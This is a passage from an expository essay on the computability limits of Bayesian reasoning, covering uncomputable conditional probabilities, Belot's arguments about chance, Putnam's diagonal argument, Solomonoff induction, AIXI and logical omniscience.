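Suppose an agent measures X and finds that its first m binary digits are all 0, so X is below 1/2^m. Then Y can't be below aₘ, because otherwise the rule would have moved X to 1/2^m or higher. Later terms only move X within the range below 1/2^m, so Y is uniform between aₘ and 1. If X is exactly 0, Y is uniform between α and 1.

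If programs 1 and 3 stop almost at once and program 2 is still running after three steps, then a₁ and a₂ are 0.5 and a₃ is 0.625. After m zeros, the probability that Y is above 0.9 is 0.1/(1 − aₘ), which is 0.20 after one or two zeros and about 0.27 after three. If program 2 stops after a billion steps, it adds 0.25 to later terms of the sequence, and the probability rises to at least 0.8. The agent can keep improving its lower bound but can't tell how far the bound still has to rise. If the limit is below 0.9, a program that could compute the probability given X = 0 could also compute α.

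So far only one reading leads to an uncomputable distribution, and the agent will almost certainly never get it. Bauwens and colleagues therefore change the rule. If aₙ is the first term above Y, they cut X off after n − 1 binary digits and replace the rest with zeros. A reading whose digits never settle into all zeros or all ones can't have been cut off, so Y must be above α. Every such reading leads to the same uncomputable distribution, and together these readings have probability 1 − α.

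In this version, though, a tiny difference in the reading can change the answer a great deal. If X is exactly 1/2, Y is almost certainly below α, but some readings arbitrarily close to 1/2 put Y above α. A program that reads X digit by digit can only compute answers that vary continuously with X, so these jumps alone would prevent it from computing the conditional probabilities. Ackerman and colleagues construct a case where conditional probabilities are uncomputable even without such jumps.

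### Hiding the halting problem in the digits

Suppose we pick program n with probability 4/5^n and run it. After each step, we toss a fair coin to produce one binary digit of X. If the program stops at step k, we instead produce digit k with a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3, then return to the fair coin. If the program never stops, every digit comes from the fair coin. We can follow this recipe for as many digits as we like, so the joint distribution of the program and X is computable.

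An agent now learns X exactly and updates its probabilities for which program was picked. Suppose program 1 is a simple loop that obviously runs forever, and the agent compares it with program 2. Program 1 has a prior probability of 0.80 and program 2 has 0.16, so the prior odds of program 2 against program 1 are 0.20.

| Program 2 | Odds after learning X |
|---|---|
| Stops at a step where X has a 0 | 0.20 × 4/3 ≈ 0.27 |
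| Stops at a step where X has a 1 | 0.20 × 2/3 ≈ 0.13 |
| Never stops | 0.20 |

If an agent could compute the two conditional probabilities accurately enough to tell these odds apart, it would know whether program 2 stops. The same comparison works for every other program, so the agent could solve the halting problem.

The update is easy when the agent has only the first m digits of X. The agent runs a program for m steps. If the program has stopped, the agent multiplies the program's odds against program 1 by 4/3 or 2/3, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Each program's odds change at most once, but the agent can't know whether a program that is still running will stop later.

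Ackerman and colleagues prove that a method for computing the conditional probabilities would solve the halting problem even if it worked only for a set of readings with total probability above 5/6. In a second version, they replace the coin's bias with a smoother one, so that the conditional probabilities vary continuously with the reading everywhere, but these probabilities are still uncomputable.

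The difficulty also has an upper limit, since an agent that somehow knew which programs stop could compute all the conditional probabilities in the first version. More generally, the 2015 paper shows that when the conditional probabilities vary continuously, finding them is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence without knowing how fast it converges.

### When a program can do the update

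A single program can update any computable joint distribution on evidence that has positive probability, such as a reading on a digital display. It only needs a way to check, with probability 1, whether a random draw fits the evidence. The program can use the rejection sampling described earlier, which is slow when the evidence is rare.

Exact readings are also manageable if a program can compute their likelihoods. At 4 °C, the density of the temperature is 0.1 before a frost and 0.02 otherwise, so the probability of frost is

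(0.20 × 0.1) / (0.20 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 5/9

with no need to take a limit. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this works whenever the density of the reading, given each hypothesis, is bounded and computable. In their halting example, no single program can compute the densities for all hypotheses, because they depend on which programs stop.

Adding noise to a measurement can give it a computable density that it lacked before. Suppose the agent observes X + E instead of X, where E is a random error, independent of everything else, with a bounded and computable density. The likelihood of a reading r when the true value is x is then the density of E at r − x. This makes the update computable for any computable joint distribution of X and Y.

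For example, suppose that in the first construction with the rising sequence, E follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the reading is 0. The agent weights each possible value of X by how likely an error of −X is. The sequence changes X by less than a millionth after its twentieth term. This hardly affects the weights, so a program can ignore the later terms unless it needs extreme accuracy.

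The agent can't always approximate the answer for an exact reading to a given accuracy by assuming a tiny amount of noise. In the halting example, the probabilities approach the exact ones as the noise shrinks. But no program can work out how little noise is enough for a given accuracy, because it could then compute the exact probabilities too.

### Whether real evidence is ever exact

Every recorded instrument reading has finitely many digits. Under a prior that spreads probability smoothly over a range, such a reading has positive probability, so an agent with a computable prior can compute the update. In the rising-sequence example, the correct probability that Y is above 0.9 after three zeros is 0.27, and an ideal agent with the same prior and the same digits would give the same answer. The ideal agent has an advantage only when the evidence is infinitely precise, and neither agent will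 receive such evidence.

The theorem matters more for statistical modelling. Statisticians often treat readings as exact real numbers because densities are easier to work with than narrow intervals. Most of their models have computable densities, which is why many statisticians regard this kind of updating as routine. The noise doesn't have to be independent of the quantity being measured. A thermometer's error may grow with the temperature, but the density result still applies if a program can compute how likely each reading is at each true temperature. Nobody can write software that handles exact readings for every model a user might describe. However, the known counterexamples have the halting problem built into their data, and there is no sign that ordinary measurements contain anything similar.

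### Chances that no computable agent can follow

Even if evidence is limited to finitely many digits, the prior itself may have to be uncomputable. The philosopher David Lewis held that facts about chance are facts about patterns in what happens. On his Best System Account, the chances in a world are those given by the theory that best balances simplicity and informativeness about that world. He also held that a rational agent's credence, or degree of belief, should follow chance. For example, an agent who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident in heads.

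Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, argues that these two ideas are hard to combine for computable agents. He models a world as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the agent's evidence is always a finite initial stretch with positive probability. The norm requires the agent's probability for any event, conditional on a certain law describing the chances, to equal the event's chance under that law. To have such conditional probabilities, the agent must give every possible law a positive prior probability.

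Suppose that every sequence a program can produce has a law that makes it certain. If the agent initially gives one such sequence a probability of 0.01, and it occurs, the agent must eventually learn to predict it. As the digits come in, the total initial probability of all other sequences that still fit them shrinks towards 0. Once that total is below 0.0001, the agent gives the correct next digit a probability of at least 0.01/0.0101, or about 99%.

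But for any computable prior, we can write a program that produces a sequence the agent never learns. At each step, the program calculates which digit the agent expects and outputs the other one. (No program can always determine whether two computable numbers are equal, so Belot uses a cut-off that the agent's probabilities never equal.) The agent must have given this sequence probability 0, which violates the norm.

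The argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Putnam's point as a conflict between two computability requirements for a universal predictor.

Belot (2024), in *Unprincipled*, tests five simple theories of chance.

| Theory | Worlds with chances | Can any prior satisfy the norm? | Can a computable prior? |
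|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Determinism | Every sequence was certain to occur | No | No |
| Computable Super-Determinism | Only computable sequences, each certain to occur | Yes | No |
| Basic Frequentism | The chance of a 0 is its long-run frequency, if there is one | No | No |
| Computable Frequentism | The same, but only for computable frequencies | Yes | No |
| Toy Best System | Computable sequences were certain to occur; others follow computable frequencies | Yes | No |

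Even an ideal agent fails under Super-Determinism and Basic Frequentism, because they have uncountably many laws and no prior can give every one of those laws positive probability.

Belot considers several ways to avoid the conclusion and finds problems with each. Giving up countable additivity doesn't help. Excusing the agent from following laws to which it gives probability 0 makes the norm too weak, since an agent certain from the start that a coin is fair would satisfy it however lopsided the results. A weaker norm could require only that the agent's predictions of the next digit approach the chances. A prior that spreads probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin meets this requirement for every computable frequency, but no computable prior meets it for every computable sequence.

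The most promising response is to recognise fewer laws. If one program can calculate all the laws on a numbered list, the agent can give law k a weight of 1/2^k. This prior is computable and satisfies the norm, provided each law is certain to hold if it gives the chances and at least one law allows every finite stretch of digits. No such list covers all computable sequences, and Belot worries that any stopping point is arbitrary because we can always add more laws. But in one sense, the sequences a computable agent can learn are those a program can produce quickly. A theory of chance that favours simplicity could reasonably leave out the others, so the argument seems to be a weaker objection to Lewis's general approach than to the demand that every computable sequence have a law.

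Like Lopez-Wild, Belot will not accept a norm that no computable agent could satisfy, and he compares it to requiring agents to solve the halting problem.

### Rules of induction for a scientific language

Putnam also wanted a logic of induction that covered a language rich enough for science and gave probabilities a machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how badly these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. The standard approach, due to Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. It also requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Anyone who had these probabilities could read off which arithmetical statements are true. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can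 define the set of true statements, so a program couldn't compute the probabilities even if it knew which programs stop.

Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirement so that the agent has to be certain only of what it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Some priors of this kind are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges on each probability. Probabilities conditional on evidence are also computable in the limit if the evidence has positive probability. The approach can't do better than this, and the agent never knows how close its current guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. In the rising-sequence example, by contrast, each guess was a lower bound. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite reasoners, probabilities that are computable only in the limit are as useless as ones that arithmetic can't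 define at all.

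## A prior over every computer program

Belot's computable agents failed because they gave some computable sequences probability zero. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives positive probability to every sequence a program can produce. Most Bayesians hold that any prior rests on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Sterkenburg reports that some advocates of Solomonoff's prior think it escapes this limitation and comes close to solving the problem of induction, the question of what justifies predicting the future from the past.

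### Weighing programs by their length

The agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each digit before it appears. To define the prior, we imagine writing a program at random, with one toss of a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 20 bits then has probability 2^−20. The weight of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

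The sum leaves out longer programs made by adding bits to a program that has already printed x. The computer has to be universal, meaning that it can run a program written for any other computer if we put a suitable interpreter in front of the program.

A list of a thousand 0s has a fairly large weight, because a short program can print it. A typical list of a thousand coin tosses has a weight of around 2^−1000, because hardly any program can print it without containing the whole list.

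Suppose that only three programs print 0101.

| Length in bits | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16/512 | 0 |
| 8 | 2/512 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0 |

The string 0101 has weight 19/512, and 01010 has weight 17/512. After seeing 0101, the agent therefore uses ordinary conditionalisation and gives probability 17/19, or about 0.89, to the next digit being 0.

Some programs print a few digits and then print nothing more, so the weights of 01010 and 01011 can add up to less than the weight of 0101. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two predictions for the next digit so that they add up to 1.

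### How many errors the agent can make

Suppose the digits come from a random source with a 100-bit description, meaning that some 100-bit program turns coin tosses into digits with the same probabilities as the source. A randomly written program has probability 2^−100 of starting with those 100 bits, and the bits after them can serve as the coin tosses. If μ(x) is the source's probability for a string x, then

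M(x) ≥ 2^−100 × μ(x)

This inequality limits how much worse the agent can do than a forecaster who knows μ. We penalize each of them by −log₂ p when they gave probability p to the digit that appears, so the penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 2 for a probability of 1/4. The agent's total penalty never exceeds the forecaster's by more than 100, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg shows that the same holds for any Bayesian prior, with 100 replaced by −log₂ of the weight the prior gives to the source.

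Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a bound on squared errors. If the agent gives the next digit being 1 a probability m and the true probability is q, its expected extra charge is at least (2/ln 2)(m − q)². So over the whole endless sequence,

expected total of (m − q)² ≤ 100 × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 34.7

The agent can therefore expect to be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,470 times. If the source is a deterministic program, the product of the probabilities that the agent gives to the actual digits can't fall below 2^−100, so the agent can give the actual digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. We can't tell from the bound when these errors will happen.

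The bound also depends on the programming language. If the source's description needs a 1,000-bit interpreter in another language, the bound rises by about 347. A language can also give any computable sequence a very short program. For example, reserving the one-bit program "0" for a sequence gives it a weight of at least one half. Many people regard this freedom to choose the language as the main difficulty for Solomonoff's theory.

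Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. He shows that the same family of priors can be defined in ways that give short programs no special role. The error bound requires only that the true source have positive weight. A larger weight tightens the bound, but this doesn't establish that short programs should get larger weights.

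### Weights that only rise

Leike and Hutter describe a simple way to approximate M(x). We run all programs in parallel, gradually increasing the number of programs and steps, and add 2^−length whenever a program finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x).

Now suppose the example also includes a 4-bit program that has so far printed only 010. Its weight is 32/512, more than the combined weight of the other three programs.

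- If it goes on to print 01010, the probability of a 0 after 0101 rises from 0.89 to 49/51, or about 0.96.
- If it prints 01011, the probability falls to 17/51, or about 0.33.
- If it never prints another digit, the probability stays at 0.89.

The agent can't work out in general which of these will happen, because it would have to solve the halting problem. Each weight only rises, but a prediction is the ratio of two weights, so it can rise or fall. The agent therefore can't even treat its current estimate of a prediction as a lower bound.

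### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable prior covers all computable sequences. Putnam gave the argument in 1963, and Belot adapted it for his computable agents. For any computable predictor that always gives an answer, some program defeats it by printing, at each step, the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous, is an example. After n digits, k of them 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next digit is 1. At the start the two digits are equally probable, and the program prints 0 when there is a tie. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the program prints 1. The digits are now equally probable again, so it prints 0. This repeats forever, so the sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is the easily recognised pattern 010101...

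We could repair the rule by giving some prior probability to the alternating sequence, but the same construction would then produce a new sequence on which the repaired rule fails. No finite number of repairs is enough, nor is any infinite list of repairs that a program can generate.

An agent eventually learns to predict any sequence to which its prior gives positive probability. A computable prior must therefore give probability zero to the computable sequence constructed to make its predictions fail, so no computable prior can give positive probability to every computable sequence.

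This also explains why Solomonoff's sum includes programs that stop printing digits. If a program could list exactly those programs that print digits forever, we could weight them and get a computable prior that covers every computable sequence. Putnam's argument shows that no program can produce this list. Listing all programs is easy, however, and lets us approximate the weights from below.

A program can approach the prior's probabilities from below, but not the agent's predictions. Sterkenburg's proof supposes that a program could do this for the predictions too. We print 1s until that program confirms that another 1 has a probability above one half, then print a 0, and start again. The confirmation always comes eventually, because the agent learns every computable sequence, including any that ends in endless 1s. But the digits we print also form a computable sequence, and the agent expects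 a 1 just before each of its infinitely many 0s, so it fails to learn this one, which is a contradiction.

In practice, an agent that uses Solomonoff's prior has to stop calculating and act on its current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the agent is a computable predictor, and there is some sequence it fails to predict. If no program could make that decision, the agent is using an ability that no bounded reasoner has.

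### AIXI and the levels of uncomputability

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action. Each possible environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and shorter programs again get more weight. AIXI looks ahead through possible actions and observations, much like a planner that can't observe the environment's state directly. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

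Logicians rank uncomputable problems by how much help a program would need to solve them. A problem is computable in the limit if some program can make a series of guesses that converges on the answer. A program that could look up the answer to any halting question could solve every such problem outright, but it still couldn't solve the problems ranked as harder.

| What the agent wants to find | How close a program can get |
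|---|---|
| The weight of a string | Approaches it from below |
| The probability of the next digit | Converges on it, but not steadily from either side |
| The weight of a string, ignoring programs that fall silent | With some universal computers, cannot even converge on it |
| AIXI's best action | Cannot converge on it in general |
| An action almost as good as AIXI's best | Converges on one |

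Leike and Hutter proved the results about weights and predictions. Ignoring programs that stop printing makes the problem harder because the agent has to know which programs will print forever, and no finite amount of output can confirm that. Their companion paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), proves that AIXI is not, by default, computable in the limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) places AIXI one level above what is computable in the limit, so a program that could look up whether any given program halts could converge on AIXI's choice.

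If AIXI can choose any action within a fixed margin of the best, it is only as hard to compute as Solomonoff's predictions. Without the margin, a program may never settle on one of two equally good actions, because its estimates of their values may keep changing order forever. The margin lets it keep its current choice as long as the other action isn't clearly better.

AIXI can also perform badly even if we assume it can do the calculation. Suppose the hypothesis "uncovered trees always die" is very short in its programming language. An AIXI that looked after an orchard might then cover the trees every night and never find out that the hypothesis was false. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI explores too little to overcome this kind of bias in its prior. They describe another agent that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible, and its choices are computable in the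 limit.

### Limits on length and running time

Everything is computable if the agent considers only programs of at most 100 bits and runs each for at most a million steps. Checking whether one program prints x within the limit is quick. Finding the total weight of all the programs that do is a counting problem, like exact inference in a Bayesian network.

There are 2^100 programs of exactly 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, a machine would take 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. A 100-bit program is only about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text, and each further bit doubles the time. Sampling programs at random doesn't help much, since the chance of drawing a particular 100-bit program is 2^−100.

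AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs for choosing actions that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each program estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl uses only programs for which it has found a proof that the estimate isn't too high. It then follows the one with the highest estimate. Choosing an action takes about t × 2^l steps, which grows exponentially with l.

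Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed priors replace the sharp time limit with a penalty. In a simple version, each doubling of the running time halves a program's weight. A 20-bit program that needs 2^30 steps to print a string then counts for as much as a 50-bit program that prints it almost at once. This prior is computable because all the programs still running after T steps can together add at most 1/T to the string's probability. The agent therefore always knows a limit on its error, which it doesn't with Solomonoff's prior.

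But the error has to be small compared with the weight of the data. A string of 100 digits with no pattern has a weight of at most about 2^−100, so this bound is useful only if T is well above 2^100.

Since these priors are computable, Putnam's construction applies to them too. The program that defeats such an agent may be short, but it has to repeat the agent's whole calculation to print each digit. If the agent runs 2^100 programs for a million steps each, that takes more than 10^36 steps per digit. Generating the sequence therefore takes longer than the time limit the agent assumed, and an agent with good reason to think that its surroundings don't depend on such long calculations has little reason to worry about it.

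### Neural networks as universal predictors

Sterkenburg cites recent attempts to get the benefits of Solomonoff's prior from neural networks. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, stopping each program after a limited number of steps. The long calculation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes only a single pass through the network.

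This kind of training lowers a network's average error on the output of random programs. It doesn't guarantee low error on any particular sequence, just as Liu's investor could do well on average without guaranteeing a good choice after every report. Once training has ended, a program also needs only one pass through the network per digit to produce the sequence that defeats it.

In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg examines in detail, Chris Mingard and colleagues tested whether untrained neural networks are biased toward simple functions. They gave fully connected networks random parameters and recorded which yes-or-no function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity, measured with a standard compression method. How they drew the parameters made little difference. They saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior, in which every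 hypothesis is possible but simpler ones are exponentially more probable.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little. Every computable predictor gives higher probability to strings that are short in some system of description, so a bias towards simplicity means something only relative to a particular compression method. Any computable predictor also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal computer and limits on its resources. He thinks it would be more useful to ask which kinds of data suit the network's particular biases.

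His objection seems right as far as the theory goes. An approximation loses the guarantee that made Solomonoff's prior attractive, so it has to be tested on actual data like any other method. Sterkenburg also describes a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Advocates of Solomonoff's prior say that approximations overcome its uncomputability, and that the choice of language doesn't matter because different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. But two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so the advocates can't rely on both replies.

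### Predictors that sometimes don't answer

Putnam's construction needs a predictor that always gives an answer. If the predictor might run forever, the program built to defeat it might get stuck waiting. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot describes a 1975 method by Karlis Podnieks that takes advantage of this.

After n digits, the method considers only the programs numbered up to log₂ n. It runs them in parallel until one has reproduced all n digits and printed another, then predicts that digit. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so the method never uses it again. After a billion digits it has considered about 30 programs, so it has made at most about 30 wrong predictions.

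If program N produces the sequence, the method may fail to answer during the first 2^N digits, but it always answers after that. The proportion of digits it fails to predict therefore shrinks to zero on every computable sequence. No method that always answers can match this, and no computable method, whether or not it always answers, can fail only finitely many times on every computable sequence.

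The guarantee is of little practical use. With N = 20, the method may fail to give an answer at any point in the first million digits, and the agent can't tell whether a missing answer will eventually arrive. A 100-bit program could have a number near 2^100, and then the method might give no answer for 2^(2^100) digits.

Belot also asks whether computable Bayesian agents are at a disadvantage compared with other computable learners. In one sense they aren't, because whenever a computable learner can successfully predict every sequence in some class, a computable Bayesian agent can too. But the Bayesian agent may end up always favouring the correct digit without ever becoming nearly certain of it. It may also have to use a prior that ignores some of what it knows, such as the fact that a program produced the sequence. For the different task of testing theories, *The Computable Testability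 of Theories* reports a computable method that is more reliable than even some highly idealised Bayesian agents.

### Convergence to the truth

By a classic theorem, a countably additive Bayesian agent must be certain, before seeing any data, that its probability for the true answer to a question about the sequence will approach 1. "Certain" here means probability 1 under the agent's own prior, so convergence can still fail on some sequences, as long as the agent gives them a total probability of zero. Huttegger and colleagues identify these sequences for agents with computable priors.

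Their answer uses the theory of algorithmic randomness, which defines when a sequence is typical of what an agent expects. Lopez-Wild explains the standard definition in *Testing for Priors*. A test is a program that lists finite strings in stages, and the agent's prior probability that the sequence begins with a string from stage n must be at most 1/2^n. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a string from every stage, and it is random relative to the prior if it fails no test. For an agent that expects fair coin tosses, stage n might list only the string of n 1s, in which case the sequence 111... fails.

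The set of random sequences has probability 1, and these sequences obey statistical laws, such as heads having a long-run frequency of one half for a fair coin. Logicians distinguish several strengths of randomness by varying which tests a sequence must pass.

In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Huttegger and colleagues showed that the sequences that guarantee convergence to the truth are exactly the algorithmically random ones. On a sequence that isn't random, an agent can fail to converge. For example, an agent that expects fair coin tosses assigns probability zero to the hypothesis that the sequence 010101... will alternate forever. Even if the hypothesis is true, the agent's probability stays at zero no matter how much of the sequence it sees.

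This result doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument. The sequence that defeats a computable agent is never random relative to that agent's prior, because a test can list longer and longer beginnings of the sequence, and their probabilities shrink to zero. More generally, a computable sequence is random relative to a computable prior only if the prior gives it positive probability, so the theorem adds no computable sequences to those the agent's prior already covers.

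### Whether the agent is too sure of itself

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that the convergence theorem shows Bayesianism requires agents to be certain that they will find the truth, and that a theory of rationality shouldn't require this. Much of the support for his objection comes from a second way of measuring the size of a set of sequences, which doesn't use the agent's probabilities.

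In one game, two players build a sequence by taking turns adding as many digits as they like. A set of sequences is topologically typical if the second player can guarantee that the result belongs to it, whatever the first player does.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the digits are fair coin tosses, and divides the other 50% among all the sequences that end in 0s forever, giving some probability to each. It wants to know whether the actual sequence ends in 0s forever. On each turn, the second player adds 0s until the agent is more than 90% confident that every later digit will be 0, then adds a 1. The finished sequence has infinitely many 1s, so it doesn't end in 0s forever, yet the agent becomes more than 90% confident infinitely often that it does. The sequences on which this agent fails are therefore typical, although the agent gives them a total probability of zero.

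One reply uses algorithmic randomness. Each time the second player adds the 1, an event occurs that the agent had given a probability below 10%, so the probability of n such events is below 1/10^n. A program can detect these events, which gives a randomness test that the sequence fails. So the agent's certainty that it will converge amounts to certainty that it won't face an endless run of events it considers improbable, which seems much less arrogant. Huttegger and colleagues use their results to answer several sceptical arguments about convergence theorems.

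A sceptic can respond that the agent's own prior defines what counts as random. The guarantee then holds if the world is broadly as the agent expects, but the agent has no independent reason to think it is. The reply explains what the agent is certain of, but doesn't show that this certainty is justified.

Whether typicality and probability differ depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of questions for which convergence is also typical in the topological sense, but finds that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which failure is typical. In the example, no finite number of digits could confirm or rule out that the 0s go on forever.

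Randomness also helps explain when computable agents with different priors come to agree. Zaffora Blando shows that if two such agents agree on which sequences are random, more data will eventually bring their opinions together, with probability 1. Agreeing on this amounts to expecting the same general regularities in the data. Lopez-Wild suggests using tests to choose a prior. Someone facing a box of odd-looking coins may have no precise probabilities but still be able to describe, stage by stage, sequences that would be surprising. Lopez-Wild proves that some computable prior always fits such a description.

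Similar results hold for statistical models, where the agent tries to learn a fixed quantity that governs the data, such as a coin's bias. In *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider models where the long-run data determine the quantity, as the frequency of heads determines a coin's bias. They prove that an agent with a computable prior learns every value that is random relative to that prior.

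The agent may fail to learn values that aren't random, and these can include simple ones. Suppose each observation is a whole number, and the agent has to learn how probable each of the infinitely many numbers is. David Freedman proved in 1965 that failure to learn is topologically typical in this model. Huttegger and colleagues show that the problem also affects computable agents. However closely we specify a prior and a true distribution in finitely many respects, some computable prior and computable distribution fit the specification even though an agent with that prior doesn't reliably learn that distribution.

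## Probabilities for mathematical statements

A ticket pays $1 if the digit in decimal place 10^100 of π is a 7. Nobody has calculated this digit. A machine that took one step for each place, at 10^18 steps a second, would need 10^82 seconds to reach it. A reasoner who can't do the calculation, and knows of nothing that favours one digit over another, would reasonably value the ticket at 10 cents, while the ideal Bayesian agent would value it at either $0 or $1.

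Arithmetic already determines the digit, and under the probability axioms an agent can't be less confident of a statement than of anything that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain the consequence in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because every statement implies any statement that must be true. The agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, then by the same argument the agent must be certain that it isn't.

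A coherent agent must be certain of every logical truth, and at least as confident in anything that follows from a statement as in the statement itself, however long the proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, finds it absurd that 0 and 1 could be the only rational probabilities that a distant digit of π has a particular value, and considers 1/10 perfectly rational.

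Conditionalisation doesn't help, because it describes how an agent learns from observation. Someone who calculates a digit observes nothing new about the world, and an ideal agent has nothing to learn from the calculation. The betting argument for coherence also sets a demanding standard here because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't to guarantee a profit. For example, a bookmaker who has worked out that the digit is a 3 is sure to gain by selling our reasoner the ticket for 10 cents.

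### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for all statements of arithmetic, with probability 1 for the standard axioms. Every statement that the axioms prove would then have probability 1, and every statement that they refute would have probability 0. If we ran the program with an accuracy of within 1/4, it would return at least 3/4 for a provable statement and at most 1/4 for a refutable one. We could then use it to build a second program that always stops, answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and gives either answer to the rest.

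If the axioms are consistent, no such sorter exists. The proof resembles Putnam's diagonal argument.

1. Write a program D that begins by constructing the statement "D stops and prints 1". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. D hands this statement to the sorter. If the answer is "yes", D prints 0. If the answer is "no", D prints 1. The sorter always stops, so D does too.
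3. If D prints 0, the axioms refute the statement, because a proof can go through D's calculation step by step. The sorter should have answered "no". If D prints 1, the axioms prove the statement, and the sorter should have answered "yes". It was wrong in both cases.

Rough coherence is impossible for the same reason. No program can even keep every provable statement above 0.7 and every refutable one below 0.3.

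The finite version of the problem is milder. A formula built from n yes-or-no propositions is a logical truth if it is true in all 2^n states, and coherence requires the agent to give it probability 1. Even short logical truths can be easy to miss. "If A then B, or if B then C" is one, at least when "if" means what it does in logic, because the first half is true whenever B is true and the second half is true whenever B is false.

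An agent that is certain of a single state, such as the one in which all n propositions are false, only has to check one row of the truth table. But an agent that gives every state a positive probability gives probability 1 to all logical truths and nothing else, so to compute its probabilities exactly, it has to decide which formulas are logical truths. This is as hard as satisfiability, because a formula is a logical truth exactly when its negation can't be made true. Checking a finite list of probabilities for coherence is a separate difficulty.

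Still, a program can always go through every state, and sampling often gives a good estimate. In arithmetic, no program can guarantee even an error below 1/4.

### Allowing for ignorance of logic

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that coherence should depend on what the agent knows. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, he counted a proposition as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false. The reasoner with the ticket knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so the probabilities of the ten digits should add up to 1, but no single digit needs a probability of 0 or 1.

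Hacking did not require people to know anything that follows from what they know, even by the simplest step. Suppose a fruit grower knows that a warning always means frost and that there is a warning. On Hacking's proposal, the grower still need not be confident of frost. Hacking argued that such people could nevertheless lose money to a bookmaker who knows no more than they do. Eells objected that such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence the person hasn't noticed, so people would count as rational as long as they didn't notice their mistakes.

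Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps more of the logic. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity was found to explain it, and this discovery was strong evidence for the theory. An ideal agent would already have known both the orbit and its logical connection to the theory. Garber treated "the theory entails the orbit" as a separate proposition with a probability between 0 and 1, so that an agent could conditionalise on it. He also limited the agent to propositions relevant to the problem.

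The agent must still be certain of every logical truth it can build from those propositions. This is the same finite problem as before, manageable with thirty propositions but not with three hundred. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss logical truths because they have limited time and memory, not because they have a limited vocabulary.

Even if an agent had to accept only the obvious consequences of what it accepts, it would have to accept the conclusion of every proof, because a long proof consists of obvious steps. Once it accepted one step, it would have to accept the next. Skipper and Bjerring call this a collapse into full omniscience.

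They avoid the collapse by counting steps of reasoning. Suppose B follows from A in at most n steps, and an agent is 70% confident in A. After reasoning for at most n steps, the agent can be at least 70% confident in B. A statement n steps beyond B may be 2n steps from A, which exceeds the limit, so the collapse doesn't happen.

To make this work, they let the agent give probability to impossible worlds, where A can be true and B can be true while "A and B" is not. The usual formula for conditional probability then makes little sense, so they define conditional probability by counting the worlds in which both A and B hold. A more serious problem seems to be that reasoning in their framework can't lower a probability, because it adds statements to a world but never removes any. After calculating that the digit is a 3, our reasoner can become certain that it is a 3 and not a 7, but the 0.10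 they gave to "it is a 7" stays at 0.10.

Skipper and Bjerring describe only what an agent can infer. They doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences, because an agent that drew every conclusion it could would fill its mind with trivialities.

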